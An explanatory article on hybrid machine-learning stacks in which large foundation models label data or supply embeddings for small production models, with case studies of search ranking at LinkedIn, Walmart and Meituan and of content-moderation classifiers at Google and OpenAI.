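# Foundation-model embeddings and labels in specialized production models

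## What a hybrid of large and small models is

A hybrid stack is a production system in which a large model supplies labels, examples, vectors or features to a smaller model, and the smaller model makes the decision that reaches the user. Companies build these systems to order search results, recommend videos, filter job matches, check posts against content rules and make predictions from tables of records. The large model is nearly always a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks), such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The small model may be a compact neural network or something simpler, such as a set of decision trees.

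The main reason for this arrangement is speed. The American retailer Target handles millions of searches a day over tens of millions of products, and its ranking step finishes within 50 milliseconds for 95 percent of requests, according to *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026). At the job site Indeed, a version of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 took 6.7 seconds to assess a match between a job and a job seeker, according to *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs*, a survey of industry systems.

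The large model doesn't have to run while the user waits. A product description doesn't change between one night and the next day, so a large model can process it overnight and store the result in a database. Indeed's engineers had their slow model grade a sample of matches, then trained a fast classifier on those grades.

Some companies run a large model on every request. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a language model reordered property listings live inside a conversational assistant, and clicks rose by 5.3 percent over the plain retrieval order. People talking to an assistant probably tolerate a longer wait than people loading a results page. That system falls outside the definition of a hybrid because the large model itself decides the order users see. "Small" is also relative. In *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026), Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues describe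 a search ranker that is itself a language model, though a compact one that learned from larger ones.

### One search request

When a shopper types "toddler clothing" into Target's search box, scoring every product in the catalog would take far too long, so the first stage, retrieval, only picks candidates. Target runs several retrievers in parallel. One matches words, another matches meaning, and others favor products that are new, trending, seasonal or popular in the region. Each retriever passes on a fixed number of its best products, and software merges the lists and removes duplicates. The next stage therefore never handles more products than the sum of those fixed numbers, however large the catalog grows.

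Retrievers that match meaning generally work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items lie close together, and the model that turns an item into an embedding is an encoder. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A good encoder would place "toddler clothing" near a product called "2T cotton romper", even though the two share no words.

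The second stage, the ranker, puts the candidates in order. For each one, Target's software looks up stored facts such as price, brand, recent sales, the scores from the retrievers, and how often shoppers with the same query clicked on the product or bought it. A set of gradient-boosted decision trees turns these facts into a score. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits, and training fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left:

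f(q, i) = η h_1(q, i) + η h_2(q, i) + … + η h_T(q, i)

Here q is the query, i is the product, h_t is the output of the t-th tree, and η is a constant that limits how much any single tree contributes. Fixed business rules then adjust the list before the shopper sees it.

The trees learned what a good result is from shoppers' behavior. For a given query, product and week, let P be the number of sessions in which the shopper bought the product, A the number that got only as far as the cart, and C the number that ended with a click. The training label is, before rescaling,

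L = P + (P_all / A_all) A + (P_all / C_all) C

where P_all, A_all and C_all are the totals over the training data. If shoppers bought once for every five additions to the cart, an addition would count for a fifth of a purchase. No language model supplied any of these labels. In a two-week live test, the full system raised conversion, the rate at which searches lead to purchases, by 2.85 percent over the previous method, which had mixed the retrievers' lists by fixed weights. A hybrid therefore competes with small models that already work well on behavior alone.

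A large model could nonetheless enter this sequence at every stage, and at other companies it does.

| Stage | What happens while the shopper waits | What a large model may have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the query | Software tags the query and encodes it | Interpreted the most common queries |
| Retriever | A search finds the nearest stored vectors | Encoded the products; invented queries for training |
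| Ranker | A small model scores the candidates | Graded training examples; supplied vectors or descriptions |
| Final rules | Filters remove unsuitable results | Labeled the examples on which a filter trained |

The query is harder to handle because nobody knows it in advance. Yelp, the business review site, stores a language model's answers to common queries ahead of time and runs small models live for the rare ones. For sponsored search on Microsoft's Bing, *HARNESS-LM* (2026) selects a model cut down to four layers and 190 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) because it balanced speed and quality well.

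### What the large model contributes

Labels are the large model's easiest contribution to understand. A small model needs labeled examples, and careful human labeling is slow. The production ranker in Apple's App Store had learned from users' behavior and a limited set of human judgments. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) added millions of labels from a language model. The new ranker matched the text of queries more closely and gave higher positions to the apps that people went on to click or download. Labels like these are called weak labels because they come from an imperfect automatic source instead of a careful human. A label given as a probability instead of a yes or no is called a soft label.

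In distillation, a smaller model, called the student, trains on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The Chinese retailer JD.com uses distillation for product search. In *K-CARE* (2026), a teacher with 8 billion parameters labels large numbers of unlabeled examples, and a student based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, learns from those labels. The student takes roughly a tenth as long as the teacher to respond.

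A student model is only as reliable as the teacher model's labels it learns from, so people have to check those labels. Indeed's team began with 250 job matches that several people had reviewed and kept the 147 with the most certain labels as a gold set, which is a set of expert-labeled examples used to check other labels. The finished classifier scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that score measures agreement with the language model's labels, not how often those labels were right. The live test is better evidence. After the classifier filtered Indeed's invitation emails, applications rose by 4.13 percent and unsubscriptions fell by 4.97 percent.

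A large model can also generate the training examples. Amazon wanted its music search to find playlists that users had made, but these typically had a title and little else. A language model wrote a description of each playlist from its first 15 tracks, along with searches that a listener might type to find it. A model acting as labeler then scored the pairs of searches and playlists to balance good and bad matches in the training set. The retriever was trained on these pairs, which were of a kind too rare in Amazon's logs. The same industry survey reports double-digit improvements in recall, the share of relevant playlists that a search finds.

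When a hybrid uses embeddings, the large model, or encoder, produces a vector and another component performs the task. That component is often a head, a small trained part that turns the embedding into the task's answer. The encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the head trains. In *From Sessions to Serving*, Hu, Goswami and colleagues (2026) at the software company Autodesk used a ready-made text encoder to turn the title and description of each page on the company's website into a vector. A small network then adapted these vectors to visitors' behavior.

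A good description of content can still be a poor input for a ranker. When YouTube's engineers replaced the arbitrary video IDs in a ranking model with content embeddings, the results got worse, perhaps because the ranker had relied on memorizing individual videos. They then compressed each embedding into a short code of eight whole numbers, so that related videos shared parts of their codes. The ranker did better with these codes than with the arbitrary IDs, especially on new videos.

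Finally, a large model can contribute features in words or categories that a person could read. Bing's recommendation system used to represent web pages with sentences taken from them, which often led to misclassified queries. Its engineers had GPT-4 write titles and summaries for two million pages, then trained a smaller language model on the results to do the same at scale. These features can also describe users. In *TGR* (2026), the ranker takes as input stored "reasons" that a large model drew from each user's recent behavior.

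These contributions differ in how long the small model needs the large one. If a company lost access to its large model, a student trained on labels or invented examples would keep running unchanged and would become outdated only as products and language changed. A ranker that takes embeddings or written features as input would have trouble with the first new product, because no vector or description would exist for it.

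### Offline, nearline and live

Engineers sort computations by when they happen. Offline work runs on a schedule, such as once a day, with no user waiting. Live work, which many papers call online, happens during a user's request. Nearline work starts shortly after an item appears or changes, and software stores the result for later requests. Predictive Analytics World traces this three-way split to an architecture that Netflix published more than a decade ago.

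Autodesk's system has all three. An offline run produces its page vectors. As a visitor browses the site, a nearline process updates the vectors that summarize the current session and the longer history, some of which come from a large language model. When a request arrives, a small network merges the stored vectors with facts such as the visitor's location, and a similarity search finds the closest pages. The evidence that the language-model vectors help comes from an offline comparison.

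Advance computation works better for items than for users. *AIF* (2025) recomputes an item's vector only when the item's features or the model change, on the grounds that an item's attributes go out of date more slowly than a user's recent behavior. Storing results also protects the service from the large model's failures. If a user's stored "reasons" are missing or invalid, *TGR*'s ranker runs without them. The drawback is that old records may no longer fit when the large model changes. The company then needs a backfill, which means recomputing all the stored embeddings or features.

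### General-purpose and domain foundation models

Industry papers use "foundation model" for two kinds of model. A general-purpose model is trained on general text, images or both, and can do many unrelated tasks, such as grading app searches and translating a letter. A domain foundation model is trained on one kind of data, such as a platform's click histories, and is not useful for anything else.

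The payment company Visa has a domain model in this sense, described in *TREASURE* (2025). The model was trained on card transactions, and its embeddings feed a system that recommends merchants. On average, these embeddings did 104 percent better than embeddings trained only for the recommendation task. Meta's *Mosaic* (2026) is a group of encoders that learn from what users engage with, and the company's rankers take their vectors as ordinary inputs. YouTube's rankers likewise receive user vectors from a model trained on watch histories, the baseline in *TokenMinds* (2026). *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (2026) describes how the comics platform Webtoon uses one pretrained behavior model and adds a light module to it for each part of its service.

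All of these are hybrid stacks in engineering terms, with a large reusable model upstream and smaller ones downstream. But a model's size is a poor guide to the range of tasks it can do. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) lists an advertising system whose foundation models have trillions of parameters and supply training targets to smaller ad rankers. Like Target's decision trees, a model built that way cannot summarize a contract. According to the same paper's survey of earlier work, the systems it covers all assume a platform with stable, logged-in accounts, which ties them further to the platform where they were trained.

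Some systems combine a general model with a specialized one. Autodesk, for example, uses a text encoder trained on general text and feeds its vectors to a network trained on visits to one website. If such a system improves, the improvement alone does not show which part caused it.

### Bounded services

Only general-purpose models raise the question of general intelligence in full. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a large collection of services, meaning tasks performed for a client, rather than a single all-purpose agent. A hybrid stack looks like one of these services from the outside, since it takes a query and returns an ordered list, but it may depend on a model that can also write software or discuss history. The stack could therefore be a narrow service or a general model that performs the task through a small front end.

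In the usual definition, from Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, such a service is a system that produces a bounded result for a given task within limits on resources and time. Drexler similarly wrote that competitive systems must deliver results "in bounded times and with bounded resources". Target's ranker meets each condition because it returns one ordered list per query, scores a capped number of candidates, and usually has less than 50 milliseconds to do so.

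## Training a small ranker on a large model's labels

Target's decision trees learned from clicks, cart additions and purchases which results are good. But rare searches produce few clicks, and shoppers can click only on what the old ranker showed them. Many companies therefore also train rankers on relevance labels, which grade how well a result fits a query. Large models can produce millions of these labels.

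The process usually has six steps. A team writes guidelines for what counts as relevant, has a large model apply them as a judge, and compares the judge's grades with a gold set. The judge then labels many query-result pairs, and the team trains a small student model on those labels and tests it live against the ranker it would replace.

LinkedIn has published an unusually full account of this process for its job and people search. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge, and a paper by Borisyuk and colleagues describes the ranker trained on its labels.

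### Guidelines, judge and gold set

LinkedIn's guidelines set a scale for grading each result from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (great). Attributes such as location, seniority and job title get separate grades, which a weighted formula combines. A job title gets a 4 if the responsibilities match the search exactly and a 3 if the skills overlap by more than 70 percent. In one example, a search for "Admin Assistant" in New York City returned a "Mail Handler" job. The posting's header listed New York, but the description required a move to Florida. The judge gave it 0 for location and 1 for the role, for a final grade of 0.

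The original judge was OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model that applied the written guidelines. The gold set held a few hundred examples that experts on the product team had graded. Le and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average gap between two graders' grades for the same result, and D_chance is the average gap after shuffling one grader's grades. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If o3 and an expert differed by 0.3 of a grade on average, and shuffled grades differed by 1.2, kappa would be 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75.

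In people search, o3 rose from 0.67 to 0.77 after four rounds of revision, none of which retrained the model. Three rounds changed the guidelines, which often contained rules that worked badly in practice. An early version told the judge to read an ambiguous query in whichever way favored the result. "Spencer Construction" could be a company or a person named Spencer who works in construction. The judge applied this rule inconsistently and graded too generously, so the team told it to use the most likely reading instead.

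The remaining round changed the gold set. The judge had caught details in long profiles that human graders missed, and experts confirmed the errors and corrected the grades, raising kappa from 0.67 to 0.71. The corrections were probably right, but they made the gold set a less independent test. The team found these errors by looking at disagreements, so any mistake that o3 and the experts shared would have remained.

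Running o3 on every result would cost too much, so LinkedIn trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The training set held 312,000 of o3's judgments, with extra examples of grades below 4, which are rarer in practice. Training all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added weights gave the largest improvement, raising kappa in people search from 0.56 to 0.67. The 8B judge can grade tens of millions of results a day at 1/92 of o3's cost. Crowd workers would cost at least 154 times as much as the 8B judge.

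| Graders compared (weighted kappa) | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| o3 and human experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 8B judge and human experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Borisyuk and colleagues report that the 8B judge's agreement with human experts is 0.77, but the more detailed results from Le and colleagues give that figure for o3. The 8B judge agrees more closely with o3 (0.81 in people search) than with the experts, as expected, since it was trained on o3's grades.

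### Hard labels and soft labels

A student can learn from a label in two main ways. With a hard label, one answer is correct and the others are wrong. If q_k is the probability that the student gives to answer k, and y is the correct answer, the loss that training tries to reduce is

L_hard = −log q_y

With a soft label, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities p_k:

L_soft = −Σ p_k log q_k

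Reducing this loss has the same effect as reducing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The two quantities differ only by −Σ p_k log p_k, which depends on the teacher alone, so the student's training can't change it.

Suppose someone searches for "entry level data analyst", and one result is a job posting in which the employer asks for up to two years of experience but never uses the words "entry level". A teacher might give this job a 0.70 probability of being relevant, which a hard label would round up to "yes". The table compares two possible students, using natural logarithms.

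| Student's probability of "yes" | Hard-label loss | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.324 |

Training on the hard label favors the overconfident student and would keep pushing its score toward 1, while training on the soft label favors the student whose score matches the teacher's. If another job has "entry level" in its title, the teacher might give it 0.98. Hard labels would mark both jobs "yes", but soft labels would still rank the clearer match higher.

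LinkedIn's ranker estimates the probability that a result is relevant. The engineers at first made soft labels by converting the judge's grades to fixed numbers between 0 and 1. On an evenly spaced scale, a grade of 3 would become 0.75. They compared the resulting rankings by NDCG, a score that gives more weight to the top of the list:

DCG = Σ (2^(s_i) − 1) / log2(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

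Here s_i is the grade of the result in position i, and NDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions. For example, three results with grades 4, 0 and 3, in that order, have a DCG of 15/1 + 0 + 7/2 = 18.5. The best order, 4, 3, 0, would give about 19.4, so NDCG is 0.95. If the bad result came first, making the order 0, 4, 3, NDCG would drop to 0.67.

In job search, training on soft labels gave an NDCG@10 of 0.842, compared with 0.758 for training on the grades themselves. The switch also changed the model's output from a grade to a yes-or-no answer, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain. In people search, the same switch raised NDCG@5 only from 0.829 to 0.841.

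Because a ranker mainly has to get the order right, some teams train on the differences between scores. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*, used the following loss, averaged over all pairs of products i and j for the same query:

L_margin = ((t_i − t_j) − (s_i − s_j))²

In this formula, t is the teacher's score and s is the student's. If the teacher scores two products 0.9 and 0.6 and the student scores them 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is zero. The order is right, but the student's scores are far too low. A later filter that removed everything below 0.4 would drop the second product, even though the teacher scored it 0.6.

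Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, wanted scores that mean the same thing for every project. The teacher model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated each freelancer on a scale with described points, where 0.6 meant someone who could do the job after a short ramp-up. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, 2025) added the plain squared error between teacher and student scores to the margin loss. The student's average error was 0.131, compared with 0.151 using squared error alone, and its rankings also improved.

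### LinkedIn's student and the live results

The 8B judge is too slow to rank live searches, so LinkedIn's chain continues through several smaller models.

| Model | What it learns from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Written guidelines | Grades training examples for the 8B judge |
| 8B judge | o3's grades | Labels training data and monitors quality |
| Relevance teacher | The 8B judge's grades | Produces soft labels for the student |
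| Student, 0.6 billion parameters | The relevance teacher's probabilities | Ranks results |
| Pruned student, 375 million parameters | Further training after the cuts | Ranks results faster |

Training the student to score the better of two results above the worse one raised NDCG@5 in people search from 0.848 to 0.889. The fixed conversion from grades was then replaced with yes-or-no probabilities from the relevance teacher, a larger model. This raised NDCG@5 only to 0.893, but it made the student's own probabilities more reliable.

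Relevance in job search improved as the engineers increased the training data 40-fold, from 200,000 labeled pairs to 8 million, but adding more data after that brought no further gain. Borisyuk and colleagues conclude that further progress would probably need a different model or a different kind of supervision, though the plateau doesn't show which.

To make the student faster, the engineers removed its last eight layers and half of the hidden units in part of each remaining layer, then retrained it. In people search, the pruned model did as well as the full one, with an NDCG@10 of 0.865 against the full model's 0.863. In job search, pruning combined with shorter text summaries reduced NDCG@10 from 0.943 to 0.922 but increased the number of results one GPU could score per second from 290 to 2,200.

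In live use, the new job search had a 7.73 percent higher NDCG@10 than the old system and 46.88 percent fewer poor matches in the top ten. LinkedIn's own automated judge scored these results, and the ranker had learned from the same judge, so the figures partly measure how well the ranker imitates it. Daily active users, a more independent measure, rose by more than 1.2 percent. But the launch also included a new retriever, and the ranker had also learned to predict clicks and applications, so the gains can't all be attributed to the relevance labels.

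Two other live tests come closer to isolating the effect of the labels. LinkedIn added a small model distilled from the 8B judge to the system that picks jobs for its job alerts. Poor matches fell by 28.9 percent in the first test and 50.9 percent in the second, and daily active users rose by 0.12 and 0.13 percent. According to Le and colleagues, part of the increase in users came from sending more alerts, because the model found more good jobs to fill them.

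The judge can also detect problems that don't show up in user behavior. During one production fault, poor matches rose by 40 percent in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications barely changed. Le and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor relevance directly. It might also mean that some results the judge rates poor don't bother users much, at least within a week.

### Teachers at Meituan and Lazada

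At LinkedIn, o3 reached useful agreement with experts without any retraining, but general-purpose models did much worse at Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services. In *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models label about 12,000 pairs of searches and services as irrelevant, moderately relevant or relevant, and compared the results with human labels. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had a macro F1 score of 0.47 with a few examples in its prompt. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and counts the three categories equally, with 1 as a perfect score.

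The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.44 under the same conditions, and 0.72 after Meituan trained it on 7 million examples from its own platform and about 45,000 human-annotated ones. LinkedIn's repeated revision of its guidelines and the difference between the models may each explain part of the contrast. In Meituan's case, at least, the teacher was a specialized model whose skill at the task came largely from the company's own data and annotators.

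Meituan's teacher model writes out its reasoning before labeling a pair. For the search "freshly-made cocktail", its reasoning was that bars make cocktails to order, so a bar that offers cocktail sets is relevant. The teacher labeled 2.68 million pairs this way for a student based on a six-layer BERT. Trained on the labels alone, the student scored 0.695, about 97 percent of the teacher's score.

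The engineers then tried to pass on the teacher's reasoning to the student as well. During training, the student processed each pair twice, once with the teacher's reasoning attached and once without, and an extra loss pulled the two vectors together. In live use, the student gets only the search and the service. This method raised the student's score to 0.708. When the engineers attached reasoning from unrelated pairs instead, the score dropped to 0.692, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra text.

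In a two-week live test on Meituan's search ads, the click rate rose by 0.91 percent and the conversion rate by 1.06 percent over the previous BERT model. Experts who reviewed the top five results for 5,521 searches found that the rate of bad cases fell by 30.5 percentage points. User behavior seems to have changed far less than judged relevance, as it did with LinkedIn's production fault.

Lazada, an online retailer owned by Alibaba, serves six Southeast Asian countries, and no single language model was best in all of them. In *Orchestrating Heterogeneous Experts*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2026) combined three models, all trained on labels from professional evaluators, into one teacher called a mixture of experts. A small router selects two of the three models for each query and product, and a classifier takes their concatenated output vectors. The student is a ColBERT model, which represents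 a text by many vectors instead of one and matches each part of the query with the closest part of the product text.

Liu and colleagues trained one student on labels from the combined teacher and another of the same kind on labels from Sailor2-20B, the strongest single model. Human reviewers judged 8.55 percent of the first student's top results irrelevant, compared with 9.00 percent of the second's. The difference is small, and they give no margin of error, but it favored the combined teacher in all six countries. The first student also had a higher AUC, the chance of scoring a relevant result above an irrelevant one, at 91.28 percent compared with 90.39 percent. The AUCs of the two teachers were slightly closer, at 92.49 and 91.82 percent.

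### When a student overtakes its teacher

The student models at Meituan and Lazada came close to their teachers' performance but did not match it. Small models can represent fewer patterns, and they often receive less input. Meituan's BERT, for instance, takes at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a query and service together.

Walmart's student nonetheless slightly outperformed its teacher. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and had trained on human grades, while the student was a BERT model with 110 million. Shang and colleagues had the teacher score unlabeled pairs from Walmart's search logs, then trained the student on far more examples than the teacher had seen. The student kept improving as they added data, and it eventually outscored the teacher on a gold set of 32,586 pairs, even though it lacked the product descriptions that the teacher used. Walmart put the student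 into production in October 2024.

Researchers disagree about why distillation works as well as it does. One explanation that fits this case is that any random errors in the teacher's labels partly cancel out over millions of examples, so the student learns the underlying pattern. The student also learns the errors that the teacher makes consistently, because those don't cancel out.

A test can show that a student outperforms its teacher only if the correct answers come from a source other than the teacher. Walmart had human grades to test against. LinkedIn's engineers evaluated their ranker against the 8B judge's grades, so no student could have scored above the judge. Malt's main evaluation likewise treated Gemini's scores as correct.

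A better teacher can also produce a worse student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on one another's predictions of the next word. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then stopped helping and eventually made the student worse. The teacher's size affected the student only through the quality of the teacher's predictions. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the decline to a capacity gap, meaning that the teacher can learn much more than the student.

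They use a simplified mathematical model to show how a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose the right answer is a sum of many patterns, each with a weight of 1. The teacher can use the first m patterns, the student can use only the first 4, and the squares of the teacher's weights can add up to at most 4. A teacher with m = 4 can give every pattern its correct weight of 1. A teacher with m = 16 can do no better than a weight of 0.5 for each, but it is more accurate overall because it covers 12 more patterns. The student can't represent those 12, and it copies the weight of 0.5 for the first 4, instead of the correct weight of 1 it would have learned from the smaller teacher.

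Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or computation, which grew with the size of the student. Even below that amount, distillation was worth the computation only if the teacher already existed or would have other uses.

This last result probably matters less for search. A language model can learn directly from text because the text contains the correct next word. Relevance has no such built-in answer, and LinkedIn's figures show how expensive human grades are. Few companies could afford enough of them to reach the point where a teacher stops being useful. Busbridge and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold outside language modeling, or for students that learn from a teacher's final answers instead of its full probabilities, as Meituan's student did.

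The capacity gap is a more practical concern, because a company can't tell from a teacher's own score whether its student will benefit. Researchers have proposed passing the teacher's knowledge through a model of intermediate size. LinkedIn's relevance teacher is such a model, although its engineers introduced it for speed and more reliable probabilities. The surest check is to train a student from each candidate teacher and compare the students, as Lazada did.

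## Turning a written policy into a moderation classifier

A moderation classifier has to enforce a written policy, which the platform can revise at any time. Rankers can learn partly from clicks, but clicks are a poor guide to what a platform should remove. Kumar, Xi and colleagues warn in *Enhancing User Safety* (2026) that shocking ads can attract clicks, which an ad system may then treat as a sign of relevance.

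### How a model applies a policy

Moderation policies are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the social network Bluesky has about 3,000 words of policy and Meta about 26,000. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labeled under the policy, without receiving the policy text itself. It learns whatever patterns separate the violations from the rest.

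A large language model can take the policy itself as input, together with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the desired output as a probability:

P(violation | instruction, policy, content)

The instruction sets out the reviewing task and the form of the answer. Language models normally produce words, so engineers have to convert the answer into a number. At TikTok, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, used the scores l_Y and l_N that their model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

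p(yes) = e^(l_Y) / (e^(l_Y) + e^(l_N))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the probability of a violation is 0.88. A platform can choose how high this number must be before it acts, or use the number as a soft label for a smaller model.

Majumdar and colleagues tested how much of the policy a model needs. Several models reviewed 1,000 random Bluesky posts, with anything from short definitions of the forbidden categories to the full policy. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised their F1 scores by up to 25 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, with recall, the share of violations that the model catches:

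F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Given the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Human annotators judged only 27 of the random posts unsafe, so these scores are rough.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight language models trained for this task. Each takes a policy and an item and returns a verdict with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). For example, a video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and start using it without collecting any labels. The models follow the same approach as Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' verdicts. Developers can also use the teen safety prompts that OpenAI published in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for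 teens* (2026).

The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The two F1 columns cover OpenAI's 2022 moderation examples and ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Right on all policies at once | F1, 2022 examples | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
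| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the special training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column looks low because a model gets credit for an item only if it matches the gold set on every policy in the prompt. A model that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies would score about 47 percent if its errors were independent. The special training helped far more than size did, adding nearly 14 points to the 120b model, which scored less than 3 points above the 20b model.

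OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from a policy. ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools, points out that reasoning models produce hundreds of words or word pieces per decision, which makes them slower. In some launches, OpenAI has spent as much as 16 percent of its total computation on safety reasoning.

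OpenAI reduces the cost of running Safety Reasoner by having small classifiers select the content it reviews. TikTok does something similar: a light filter screens out 97.5 percent of videos, and a language model classifies the rest. In both cases the large model makes the final decision, whereas a hybrid stack would use its decisions only to train the small classifier.

### Ambiguous clauses and changing rules

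A student model copies its teacher's consistent errors, so teams look for misreadings of the policy before they label millions of items. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, policy experts maintain a gold set for this purpose (Tian, Paine and colleagues, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026). If labelers often disagree with one another, as measured by kappa, the policy may be ambiguous or their training may have failed. If they agree with one another but not with the experts, they have probably misunderstood the same rule.

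The gold set can also be used to measure a prompt's effect. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 two prompts for finding adult content, one designed to limit false alarms and one designed for balance. Compared with a single human reviewer, the first prompt caught 10.3 percentage points fewer violations, while the balanced one caught 13.5 points more. But the balanced prompt also raised the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged, by 16.5 points. Classifiers trained on labels from the two prompts would probably differ in the same way.

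In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear wording in a policy by comparing the labels that two versions of it produced. They wrote the policy and had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning. A labeling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same posts. The team reviewed only the posts whose two labels differed, correcting the labels and rewriting the unclear passages. They repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

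This saves much reviewing, but a clause that the model misreads in both versions produces no mismatch. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can alter a language model's verdict on unchanged content. Some mismatches may therefore reflect an unstable model instead of an unclear policy.

Asking models which rules they relied on can help locate unclear parts of a policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. When the models gave the same verdict, they usually cited the same rules. When one labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. A policy team could settle such cases by stating when the exceptions apply.

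Even a clear policy changes. When it does, experts at Pinterest relabel the existing gold set under the new rules, and comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content the revision affects. The team then tests every labeler, human or model, against the new labels. A trained classifier's weights still reflect the old rules, so engineers at a company that uses one also have to rerun the large model on the training items with the new policy, then retrain the classifier.

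*Case as Judge* describes a way to avoid the retraining. Its system stores past cases with their verdicts and takes a vote among the stored cases that are similar enough to a new item. When the policy changes, people update the labels on the stored cases without changing the models.

### Google's filter for offensive ads

An ad that is harmless in itself can be offensive next to a particular search. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for a dress for an 8-year-old's graduation. Google has to check about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day, each within milliseconds. Its earlier classifier was small enough to do this but was trained only on human labels, which were noisy and included very few offensive pairs. Making the classifier larger often only raised its confidence scores on the pairs it got wrong.

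The new system has a teacher model based on Google's Gemini. The teacher was trained on labels from human raters who applied detailed guidelines, and it does not receive the policy as text. Google combined the raters' answers by majority vote and kept labels only from raters who did well on a gold set of clear cases. Experts then reviewed examples that were probably mislabeled.

To find more offensive examples, the engineers built a graph that linked ads with similar images and landing pages. An algorithm started from ads that people had labeled offensive and spread the label to their neighbors. The engineers then looked for borderline pairs of searches and ads among the results. Raters labeled several thousand of these pairs to train the teacher, which labeled millions to train the student.

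Gemini was built to generate text, with each word drawing only on the words before it. The engineers removed this restriction for the teacher so that it could process the search and the ad as a whole, and they added a head that outputs the probability of the label "offensive". The teacher also receives information that the student does not, such as the titles of search results and safety scores for a written description of the image.

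The student trains only on the teacher's labels. It passes the search query, the ad's title and an embedding of the ad's image through two small ResNets, an older type of network in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The two networks run in parallel, which gives the student more capacity without making it slower.

On a test set with human labels, the student more than doubled the old classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how precise a classifier stays as it catches more violations. In a live test, it cut the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80 percent without raising the false-positive rate. The student took the same inputs as the old classifier but had a different design, so the teacher's labels may not explain the whole improvement.

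A larger Gemini model evaluated the live results. When this judge disagreed with human experts on difficult cases, a panel sided with the judge more often than with the experts. Google also designed the judge differently from the teacher to reduce the mistakes they might share. Because both are Gemini models, they probably still share some mistakes, so the test with human labels is more independent evidence.

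### Reviewing fewer ads

In earlier work at Google, described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) grouped similar image ads into clusters, had a language model review one ad from each, and applied its verdict to the rest of the cluster. Clustering, together with filters that removed duplicates and ads unlikely to break the rules, cut 400 million images to about 400,000 reviews.

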